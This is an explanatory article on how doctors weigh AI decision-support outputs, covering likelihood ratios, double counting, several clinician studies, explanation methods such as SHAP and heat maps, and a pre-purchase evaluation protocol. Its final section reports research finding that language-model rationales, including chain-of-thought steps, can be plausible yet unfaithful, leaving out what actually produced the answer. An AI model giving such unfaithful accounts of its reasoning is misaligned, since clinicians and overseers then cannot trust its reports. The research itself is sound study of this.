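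The negative result is stronger evidence than the positive one, because it divides the odds by three while a positive result only doubles them. This is easy to miss because "positive" and "negative" sound like equal opposites. A doctor who treats them as equally informative will halve the odds after a negative result and estimate the chance of infection at 33% instead of 25%. If she prescribes antibiotics whenever that chance is above 30%, she will prescribe them solely because of this mistake.

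| Estimate before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | After a negative result that the doctor treats as no stronger than a positive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 8% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% | 33% |
| 80% | 89% | 57% | 67% |

The starting estimate matters as much as the test. A woman with severe symptoms and a negative result is more likely to have an infection (57%) than one with mild symptoms and a positive result (33%).

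The same calculation works for the red score. In the Berlin reader study, the system gave a warning for 14 of the 25 patients who rejected their transplant and for 29 of the other 95, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. A doctor who would otherwise put a stable patient's risk at 5% should raise it to about 9% after a warning. That is a weak reason for a biopsy but a fair one for an earlier blood test. The counts combine yellow and red warnings, so a red one probably deserves somewhat more weight.

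### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor can multiply the likelihood ratios of two results only if the second result adds independent information. Suppose an AI tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and a urine test has 80% and 60%. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the tool and 2 for the urine test, and a negative result has 1/7 and 1/3. If the tool does not use the urine test and the two err independently, two positive results multiply the odds of disease by 6, which raises a 50% probability to 86%. Two negative results lower the same 50% to about 5%.

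If the urine test is already among the tool's inputs, and the tool makes full use of it, the doctor should ignore the separate result. The correct figures are then 75% and 12.5%. A doctor who counts the test twice after two negative results will put the chance of infection at about one in 22, when it is one in eight.

Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. If a tool uses a test result badly, the result still deserves some separate weight. The doctor's first estimate may also draw on the same information as the tool. If she started at 50% partly because the patient has had three previous infections, and the tool's output also reflects those infections, she should usually adjust her estimate less than the likelihood ratio implies. She cannot work out how much less from the published sensitivity and specificity.

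### What Danish doctors did with the same numbers

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested whether doctors give an AI result the weight it deserves. In late 2025, 372 primary care doctors from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics read six invented cases of women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each case, they estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic. Then they saw a result and answered again.

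The researchers randomly assigned 193 of the doctors to receive the result from a dipstick, a strip that detects signs of white blood cells in urine. The other 179 received it from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's medical history and the dipstick. The researchers asked the doctors to assume that the tool had clinical approval. They gave both groups the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%), so the doctors should have changed their estimates by the same amount.

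Dipstick results moved the estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. AI results moved them 7.6 points less, a 41% reduction. Much of the difference came from doctors who hardly responded. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. Huang and colleagues call these doctors non-adopters.

The doctors do not seem to have thought the AI figures were poor. Before they saw any figures, they estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at about 76% and its specificity at about 50%, both lower than the figures they later received for the AI tool. The gap was also about as large among doctors who had estimated the dipstick's sensitivity or specificity to be below the stated figures.

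The next table shows where a doctor who starts at 50% would end up, calculated from the average responses that Huang and colleagues estimated.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 67% | 25% |
| **Dipstick, all doctors** | 68% | 23% |
| **AI tool, all doctors** | 65% | 35% |
| **AI tool, without the non-adopters** | 71% | 30% |

The doctors came close to the correct answers with the dipstick, and rightly gave more weight to a negative result than to a positive one. With the AI tool, they raised their estimates after a positive result about as much as they lowered them after a negative one, as if the two results were equally informative.

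The figure of 65%, which looks nearly right, is an average of two groups. A third of the doctors barely responded, and the rest responded slightly too strongly. Only those who used the tool therefore responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick. Even for them, the claim needs some caution, because excluding everyone who barely responded is bound to make the remaining responses look stronger. The weak response to negative results appears both in the whole group and among the users, so non-adopters cannot be the only cause.

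The effect on antibiotic prescribing is less certain than the effect on estimates. Doctors prescribed in about 14% of cases after a negative dipstick and about four percentage points more often after a negative AI result, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The difference was clearer among doctors who had planned to prescribe before seeing a negative result. About 40% of them dropped the plan after a dipstick, compared with about 25% after an AI result (p = 0.037), though this comparison includes only 210 decisions.

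Huang and colleagues attribute the extra prescribing to doctors who use the tool and misread its negative results. But the prescribing figures also include doctors who ignore the tool, and they too would keep a planned prescription after a negative result. If these non-adopters were the only cause, doctors should have added fewer new prescriptions after positive AI results than after positive dipsticks, and they did not. Misreading therefore probably contributes, though the published figures do not show how much. Because the patients were invented, nobody can say which of the extra prescriptions were unnecessary.

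The doctors then assessed three more women, all with mild symptoms, and this time saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. On every screen, the researchers told about half of the doctors that the tool already used the dipstick result. These doctors should have moved their estimates about 7 points less than the others, but the two groups moved almost equally, by about 21 points. Leaving out the non-adopters made little difference, so here the finding does hold for doctors who use the tool.

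Double counting also seems to have affected treatment. When patients had mild symptoms and a positive AI result alone, doctors prescribed in about 8% of cases. The rate roughly doubled when the same doctors also saw a redundant positive dipstick result. This finding is based on 130 decisions by 80 doctors, and the cases with two results always came later in the survey, so the order may have contributed to the increase.

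More than three quarters of the doctors said it was important to see the dipstick separately, but fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the tool. A drawback of showing doctors the inputs is therefore that they may count a familiar input again, as if the tool had not already used it.

### Opacity or unfamiliarity

The experiment cannot show why doctors discounted the AI tool, because the tool differed from the dipstick in several ways. It was new, its workings were hard to inspect, and it was a computer program rather than a physical test.

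After the first six cases, Huang and colleagues asked the doctors in the AI group to write down what they had considered when deciding whether to use the result. Doctors who mentioned the tool's accuracy, or that it drew on more data than they had, were more likely to have used it. Those who called it a black box or expressed general distrust ("I don't trust AI yet", one wrote) were less likely to have done so. None of the doctors mentioned liability, though this may be specific to Denmark, where malpractice suits hardly exist.

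These answers suggest that opacity matters, but the doctors gave them after deciding. A doctor who had ignored the tool for other reasons might well call it a black box when asked. Opacity can also strengthen automation bias, as *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) argues.

Unfamiliarity explains the mistake with negative results better than opacity does. Medical schools teach doctors that a negative result on a highly sensitive test helps to rule out a disease, and Danish doctors learn this specifically about the white-cell dipstick. They had no such rule for the AI tool and did not work one out from its sensitivity and specificity alone. Opacity would not explain why doctors who were willing to act on a positive result gave too little weight to a negative one.

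Data from the national registers also point weakly towards unfamiliarity. Users of the tool were more likely to work in clinics that made heavy use of microscopes and less likely to work in clinics that relied on the telephone. Age, sex, experience with generative AI and quality of prescribing made no clear difference. Huang and colleagues compared many characteristics, so one or two of these links could be due to chance.

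Each doctor saw the tool only once, in a survey, and may respond differently with experience. The drop in rejected findings among the radiologists looking for blood clots may mean that they were growing used to the tool, or that they had stopped checking. A cleaner test would give doctors a new tool that is easy to understand, such as a short points score, with the same stated accuracy. If they discounted that tool as well, opacity could not be the main reason for the discounting.

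Explanations might help if the problem is opacity, but doctors who are merely unfamiliar with a tool need practice with feedback and to be told plainly which result is stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues also suggest setting the alarm threshold so that sensitivity and specificity are equal, because doctors already read AI results as if they were. For a tool like theirs, this would mean raising the threshold and missing more infections.

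### Correct advice that endoscopists did not take

Even when judging real images, doctors can fail to follow correct AI advice. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts, judged 96 videos with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas. In 16% of the decisions, the AI was correct and the doctor still gave the wrong diagnosis.

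This percentage understates how often the doctors failed to take useful advice, because it includes cases in which they needed no help. In 240 of the 1,034 decisions in the study's tables, the doctor was wrong without the AI and the AI was right. The doctors corrected themselves in 86 of these (36%). In another 70, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors gave up the correct answer in 20 of those (29%), so they were only slightly more likely to follow good advice than bad.

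These counts also give one answer to Grote and Berens's question. In this setting, an endoscopist who disagreed with the system should have leaned towards its answer, because when only one of them was right, it was the AI in 240 of 310 cases (77%). When the endoscopist was an expert, the AI was right in 57 of 75 such cases, nearly the same share. The share might be different in a clinic, because about half of the videos showed cancer or its precursors, which are much rarer in routine examinations.

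If the doctors had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 85% of cases instead of 74%, a gain of about 11 points. Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" would have added around 16% more correct assessments, but that figure leaves out the 55 cases in which the doctors were right and the AI was wrong. Their abstract also states that doctors changed 9% of initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. According to their tables, the 9% is a share of all changed decisions and covers just 11 cases.

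The researchers attributed the disregarded advice to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust software, especially among experts. The evidence that experts differ from others is weak because it includes only five decisions in which an expert abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI supported. In interviews afterwards, many of the doctors could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". This sounds a lot like distancing, although some may have seen something in the video that they could not put into words.

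Doctors could see, without understanding the model, whether the display's highlighting stayed in place for more than three seconds or flickered on and off. It was steady in 82% of cases where a doctor corrected a wrong answer, but in only 38% of cases where a doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one. A steady highlight may therefore deserve more weight than a flickering one, though Roser and colleagues want a larger sample before drawing conclusions about unstable predictions.

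### What to find out before relying on a tool

Doctors cannot work out likelihood ratios during a consultation without figures from someone else, so a hospital that introduces a tool should obtain those figures beforehand, preferably from its own patients. The number of patients who had the outcome matters more than the total number of patients. In Berlin, the system's sensitivity for rejection was 56%, but this was based on only 25 rejections, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 37% to 73%.

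The hospital should also ask how the tool performs in patients like the one the doctor is treating. *Augmenting the Transplant Team With Artificial Intelligence* (Clement and Maldonado, 2021) reviewed 74 articles and found that 48 cited a lack of representative data as a problem. It points out that the data used to build a model may not include difficult cases and patients on new treatments, the patients for whom doctors would most like advice.

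A tool that is accurate in similar patients can still mislead a doctor if it predicts something other than what the doctor wants to know. In a well-known example, a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ranking was correct under normal care, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a doctor who took it to mean that these patients could safely go home would have put them in danger. Users therefore need to know which outcome the tool predicts, over what period, and what treatment the patients in the original data received.

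A list of the tool's inputs shows the doctor which findings she should not count again and what the tool cannot take into account, such as a missed dose that the patient has just mentioned. It can also reveal inputs that mean different things in different places. In a hospital that routinely tests every transplant patient weekly, the Berlin system's count of laboratory values would give little indication of whether anyone was worried. Clement and Maldonado found warnings in seven articles that predictions may be inaccurate where local practice differs from the training data in this way.

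The hospital should also compare the tool with its own clinicians. Clement and Maldonado mention agreement with experts as a common measure, but note that experts can agree with a tool and be wrong. It is more useful to know whether the tool is right in the cases doctors get wrong, as the Berlin system was for seven of the rejections.

Overall accuracy can hide the lack of such a benefit. Suppose a doctor recognises 80% of infections by herself, and a tool with a specificity of 60% also detects 80%. The tool could reach that figure by detecting 90% of the infections she would recognise but only 40% of those she would miss. If its specificity is the same among the patients she believes are uninfected, it flags 40% of those who are infected and 40% of those who are not. Its likelihood ratio in this group is 1, so its result should not change her mind.

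## Choosing which explanation to show

Once a hospital knows how accurate a tool is, it must still decide what to show beside each output. The Berlin dashboard listed influential inputs, but doctors still rejected half of its correct warnings. Other displays highlight part of a scan, show similar past cases or indicate how uncertain the output is. Clinicians can use them to answer different questions, but the ones they like best do not always help them spot mistakes.

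### How a risk score becomes a list of contributions

SHAP is a common method for data in tables, such as laboratory values. It divides the gap between a patient's score and the average score among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model has only two inputs, creatinine and the number of recent laboratory tests. The average score is 10 and this patient's is 40, so the software has 30 points to divide between the two inputs. It first works out what score the model would give using only some of the patient's values, typically by replacing the others with values from other patients.

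| Inputs taken from this patient | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Creatinine only | 20 |
| Number of tests only | 16 |
| Both | 40 |

It then adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order:

- With creatinine first, creatinine raises the score from 10 to 20 (+10), and the tests raise it from 20 to 40 (+20).
- With the tests first, the tests raise the score from 10 to 16 (+6), and creatinine raises it from 16 to 40 (+24).

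Each input's contribution is its average over the two orders, so creatinine gets 17 points and the tests get 13. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than three million ways, so software for real models takes shortcuts or estimates the averages from a sample.

The finished list doesn't show how the inputs work together. Alone, creatinine adds 10 points and the tests add 6. The other 14 points appear only when both values are present, and SHAP splits them evenly between the two. A doctor who reads "+13" beside the tests may therefore overestimate how much they would matter in a patient with normal creatinine. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that lists pairs of inputs separately. In this example, it would show 10 for creatinine, 6 for the tests and 14 for the pair.

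Other methods give different numbers. If software removed one input at a time from the full record, the score would drop by 24 points without creatinine and by 20 without the tests. Those drops add up to 44 points, although the gap is only 30. LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to the patient's values and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. These methods define a contribution differently, so with more than two inputs they can also rank different ones as most important.

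An explanation that looks medically sensible may still misdescribe the model. For one patient in He and colleagues' study, lunchtime insulin was cut from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation listed this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, which is medically wrong. After the team added a rule, the explanation listed it as a reason to raise the dose. With several such rules, the share of listed items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the rules changed only the explanation, not the model that chose the dose. If the model did treat the rise in blood sugar as a reason for less insulin, the correction hid a fault that doctors needed to see.

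Even an accurate attribution describes how the model makes its prediction, not what causes the disease. A model may use the number of blood tests to predict a patient's risk, but ordering fewer tests would not lower that risk. Clinicians can more easily mistake an input for a cause when it looks like one. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that predicts when treatment will stop controlling the virus. One clinician said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, "I'll fix that more than the other" factors. Another imagined a breakdown that attributed 15% of the risk to homelessness, and would have asked social workers about housing. Housing may well help, but the breakdown doesn't show how much, because homeless patients may face other obstacles that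 the model has no data on and that housing would not remove.

### What each type of explanation can answer

| Explanation | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature attribution** | Which recorded values raised or lowered this score? | Would changing one of them help the patient? |
| **Heat map** | Which part of the image influenced the output? | What about that part suggested disease? |
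| **Similar past cases** | Which earlier cases did the model match with this one? | Is the resemblance medically relevant? |
| **Counterfactual** | What change in the inputs would change the output? | Can anyone bring about that change, and would the patient benefit? |
| **Uncertainty display** | How far could this output be off? | What is wrong with it? |

A heat map colours the parts of an image to which the model's output is most sensitive. It can show that a pneumonia model responded to something outside the lungs. But if the colour lies over the lung, the clinician still doesn't know whether the model responded to an infection, a scar or a shadow. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that many such maps do not depend on the model they are meant to explain. A buyer can ask the developer to scramble the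 model's settings and check whether the map changes.

Nicolson and colleagues used similar cases instead. Their model estimates the age of a foetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of images from its training data. The explanation is roughly that this foetus is 30 weeks old because it looks like an earlier one of 30 weeks. The team limited the display to four comparisons, which on average covered 80% of the model's reasoning.

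A counterfactual explanation might show that a patient's score would fall below the alarm threshold if creatinine were 1.4 instead of 2.0. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, who valued counterfactuals because they suggest actions. Haas and colleagues warn against reading them as treatment plans. The change that would most easily alter the output may be impossible to produce with a drug, or may leave the patient just as ill.

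Uncertainty is easy to confuse with risk. A predicted risk of 20% might have a likely range of 18% to 22% or of 5% to 50%. A doctor can plan around the figure if the range is narrow, but she would do better to gather more information if it is wide. A display of uncertainty is only useful if someone has checked it against actual results. About nine in ten of the outputs that a tool marks as 90% certain should turn out to be right, including in patients unlike those in its training data.

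### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians say they want explanations. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% thought AI provides reliable insights. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 British clinicians, mostly GPs, and found that one of their conditions for using such a tool was being able to see its rationale. Eighteen of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care, so they were mostly describing what they expected to need.

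Clinicians ask for several of the explanation types in the table. According to the review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025), they want to know which features mattered and how much, how certain the output is, and which earlier cases were similar.

Clinicians who ask for an explanation sometimes want evidence that the advice works. Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid for patients with infections. Seven preferred a fuller alert with a link to the supporting study over a brief one. Such a study can show that the advice has helped similar patients, but it doesn't explain how the software picked out a particular patient.

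Clinicians do not want to read an explanation every time. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study would open it only if the tool's risk level differed from their own impression. This saves time, and it might help a doctor who would otherwise dismiss a surprising score. But it does not help when the clinician and the model make the same mistake, because the clinician then has no prompt to open the explanation.

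In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues asked what happens when explanations conflict. They interviewed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses and showed them alerts for two patients, each with reasons from two attribution methods. For one patient, one method listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as the main factor, while the other did not include it among its three factors.

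The clinicians were not very concerned. They would assess the patient anyway, and one senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". This attitude is reasonable for an alert that only prompts a bedside visit, but it would be riskier for advice to give a particular drug for a particular reason. Both alerts were correct, so the interviews cannot show whether conflicting reasons would have helped anyone catch a false alert.

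An experiment outside medicine gives some reason for doubt. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the combined advice more often, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the two conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

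### Acceptance, confidence and discrimination

An explanation can make clinicians follow advice more often, make them more confident in their decisions, or help them tell right advice from wrong. Greater acceptance is easy to mistake for better discrimination because both can raise accuracy. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients, and a clinician who rejects its answer chooses the opposite one. Accepting more of the tool's answers would then tend to raise the clinician's accuracy, even if the clinician could not tell which answers were right.

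| | Correct outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 48 | 12 | 56 |
| **Persuasive explanation** | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| **Informative explanation** | 64 | 4 | 80 |

Without an explanation, the clinician follows 60% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones. The persuasive explanation raises both figures to 90%. She makes 18 more correct decisions because the tool is usually right, but she is no better at spotting its errors and follows six more of them. If an evaluation measured only the accuracy of her decisions, this explanation would look like a success.

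In the used-car experiment, explanations similarly improved people's decisions by making them follow the advice more, not by helping them reject it when it was wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

A 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on cases of respiratory failure. Participants saw chest X-rays with an AI model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to see heat maps as well. Unaided, participants were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat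 maps and by 4.4 points with them.

The team also built deliberately biased models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps did not help them recover. To detect the bias from a heat map, a clinician had to know what the colours meant and then conclude that the highlighted bones were not good grounds for diagnosing pneumonia.

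Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs, and only two of those found a benefit.

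The figure for decisions is also weaker than it looks, because the review includes comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. For instance, it counts a study of 35 neurosurgeons as an improvement because their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. Most of that gain came from the AI's prediction, which alone raised accuracy to 87.7%. Heat maps added less than one point, which was not statistically significant. In one emergency department, 45 physicians used a model with heat maps during real work and did not change their diagnoses at all. Most of the 51 studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias.

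In an insulin-dosing study by He and colleagues, clinicians' confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose across the same three conditions from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

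For ten cases, the team then replaced the real explanations with shuffled ones that made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanation shrank or reversed, especially among junior clinicians. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it is unclear how many doses became worse. Still, clinicians were evidently reading the explanations, not merely reacting to their presence.

### Sonographers who responded in opposite ways

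Averages can hide large differences between users. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of foetuses from ultrasound images of the head. The participants first judged 65 images unaided. At least a day later they worked with the model's estimates, and at least a day after that they also had the similar-case explanations.

The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates and to 14.3 with the explanations, but the second drop could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose slightly each time, while trust in the model did not. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for part of the change. The participants normally measure the head rather than judge it by eye, which may have made them more willing to accept help. They would still have been more accurate if they had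 copied the model's estimates, which had an average error of 9.4 days.

The explanations cut two participants' errors by about a week each and raised two others' by more than four days. One participant wrote that the explanations "did not make clear sense", so they had relied on their own skill. Another lost interest in the algorithm and stopped revealing its predictions. Both did worse than they had with the estimates alone. This looks like distancing in response to a confusing explanation rather than an unexplained recommendation. A clinician who accepts that a model is opaque may not expect to follow its reasoning, but a confusing explanation gives her a new reason to doubt it.

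Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations, so a hospital could not have used these traits to decide in advance who should see them, for example by showing them only to juniors. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them were generally the ones whose errors had fallen. This finding is tentative because there were only ten participants, but it favours letting clinicians try an explanation and turn it off if it doesn't help. One participant wrote that proof of accuracy "is as much explanation as I need".

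### Whether explanations only make wrong advice more persuasive

These results suggest a serious objection to using explanations to remedy distancing. A doctor who distances herself from a score at least avoids its errors. If a plausible list of reasons persuades her, she will follow the wrong scores along with the right ones. In one study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, clinicians preferred SHAP to other explanations in 58% of cases, yet the participants accepted 86% of deliberately misclassified cases. Citations in written advice can have the same effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that citations raised physicians' uptake of correct answers from 34% to 77% but cut their resistance to wrong ones from 92% to 35%.

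Defenders of explanations can argue that some designs help. The two studies in the review that found a safety benefit used displays designed to produce one. One approach makes it harder to accept an output without thinking. The other presents contrasting explanations. A conventional explanation supports the answer the system has already given, so a clinician who relies on it doesn't see the case against that answer.

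*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* offers some support for showing uncertainty. In this 2026 experiment on visual reasoning puzzles, people recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw the predicted probability, compared with 16.2% when they read a written explanation. With the probability, they also agreed with fewer of the AI's correct answers (75.8% against 84.2%). Both displays led to about the same overall accuracy as showing the prediction alone, so the choice between them depends on whether accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one would do more harm.

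The choice of explanation also depends on the user. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were more resilient to wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. This could help hospital staff recognise a poor product, but it is less useful to a doctor when a good product is wrong about a particular patient. The same review found that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

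*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites an experiment with both correct and incorrect recommendations, in which clinicians performed better overall with explanations. But it also lists that experiment among those in which reliance on the AI was associated with over-reliance or a related bias. The overall score counted both correct advice accepted and wrong advice rejected, so it could have risen because clinicians accepted much more correct advice, even if they rejected less wrong advice.

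An explanation seems most likely to help when the clinician can check it against the patient. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared explanations for a system that assigns cancer stages from scans. One type let radiologists verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but it did not let them check how the system had turned the lesions into a stage. The explanation that followed clinical reasoning most closely earned the most trust. This makes it attractive to buyers, but an explanation can earn more trust without exposing more errors.

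For a risk score, the equivalent of a visible lesion is a dated value that the doctor can look up, preferably with its trend. She can verify "Creatinine up 20% since March", but not "+17" beside the word "creatinine". Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study also wanted trends in vital signs rather than routine figures such as length of stay.

### A test to run before buying

A hospital can test fairly cheaply whether an explanation helps its own clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones, as long as the test includes wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports better accuracy with explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so accepting more of it would have improved their accuracy even if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong.

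Before recruiting anyone, the hospital can run the tool on past patients and compare the explanations for its correct and incorrect outputs. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends this comparison for finding the causes of errors and notes that the inputs contributing most to correct and incorrect outputs may overlap. If the explanations list much the same inputs for true and false alarms, they are unlikely to help a clinician tell the two apart.

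If the explanations do differ, the test itself could go like this:

1. Choose 40 past patients with known outcomes, 20 for whom the tool was right and 20 for whom it was wrong. Include false alarms and missed cases, and use the tool's real errors rather than invented ones.
2. Recruit at least ten of the clinicians who would use the tool, and split them at random into two groups. One group sees the explanation for half of the patients, and the other group sees it for the other half. Every case then appears both with and without the explanation, but nobody sees the same patient twice.
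3. Ask for a decision before showing the output and again afterwards, with a rating of confidence each time. Mix up the order of the cases, and do not reveal how many outputs are wrong.
4. Work out separately how often clinicians followed correct and wrong outputs, with and without the explanation, and how confident they were in each case. Look at each clinician's results as well as the average.

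With ten clinicians, this gives 100 decisions about wrong outputs with the explanation and 100 without. A difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the true margin is wider because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. A test this small can therefore detect a large harmful effect, but it cannot prove that an explanation is safe.

Half of the test outputs were wrong by design, so the hospital must then allow for how often the tool is wrong in practice. Suppose the explanation raises the share of correct outputs that clinicians follow from 60% to 75%, and the share of wrong ones from 40% to 50%. If 90% of the tool's outputs are correct, clinicians will follow about 14 more correct outputs and one more wrong one for every 100 outputs. If the outcome is rare and only 20% of alarms are correct, they will follow three more correct alarms and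 eight more false ones for every 100 alarms.

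## Checking a rationale written by a language model

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer in ordinary medical prose. The Berlin doctors fell back on their own judgement when they could not make sense of a score. Fluent reasons nearly always make sense, so a doctor may lose this prompt to use her own judgement and adopt a wrong answer that she would have ignored if given only a score. This is an inference from the interviews, since none of the studies below measured distancing.

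A language model can give readable reasons and still be opaque. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps become input for the text that follows, so they can influence the answer and often improve it. But other parts of the input can also influence the answer without appearing in the steps. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* adds that users often see only a summary of the steps, and that a smaller model may have written the summary.

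### Plausible, correct and faithful rationales

Suppose a kidney transplant patient's creatinine has risen. The patient takes tacrolimus, a drug that prevents rejection but can harm the kidney if its blood level gets too high, and started the antibiotic clarithromycin a week ago. The record ends with a nurse's guess, "tacrolimus too high?" The doctor gives the record to a language model, which recommends measuring the tacrolimus level today. Suppose also that the nurse's guess alone led to this answer, and that without it the model would have recommended a biopsy. The table shows three rationales the model might give.

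| Rationale | Plausible? | Medically correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of tacrolimus, so the level may be too high | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clarithromycin competes with tacrolimus for removal by the kidneys, so the level may be too high | Yes, to a reader who doesn't know how the body removes tacrolimus | No | No |
| A nurse's note suggests that the level may be too high | Hardly, because it gives no medical reason | Yes, as far as it goes | Yes |

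A rationale is plausible if it convinces the reader, and medically correct if its claims about the patient and about medicine are true. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies everything that was causally important and correctly describes how it led to the answer. A faithful explanation need not list every calculation, but every step it does list must matter to the answer.

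A doctor can judge plausibility by reading and correctness by looking things up, but she cannot judge faithfulness from the text. She doesn't need to for this patient, because the interaction between the two drugs is real and a blood test will show whether the level is too high. But if a later patient's nurse guesses wrong, the model may repeat that guess too and give an equally readable reason. The doctor would have learned of this weakness from a faithful rationale.

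A rationale can be faithful and still medically wrong. If a false belief about kidneys produced the recommendation, a rationale that states this belief is faithful, and a doctor who knows better can catch the error. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They include sound reasoning among the conditions for faithfulness, but also note that a model can itself reason incorrectly. It is more useful for clinicians to separate faithfulness from medical correctness, because they can check the medicine themselves.

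A language model's explanation can be correct without being faithful, even in simple arithmetic. Researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but leaves out part of what the model had done.

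### Removing the findings that a model cites

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews existing tests and calls faithfulness the clearest gap. It found no clinical study that looked inside a model, as the arithmetic study did. Clinical researchers instead alter the question given to the model and check whether its answer changes.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were current in 2025. The models had to support each step of their reasoning with a phrase copied from the question. The researchers then blacked out one of these phrases at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

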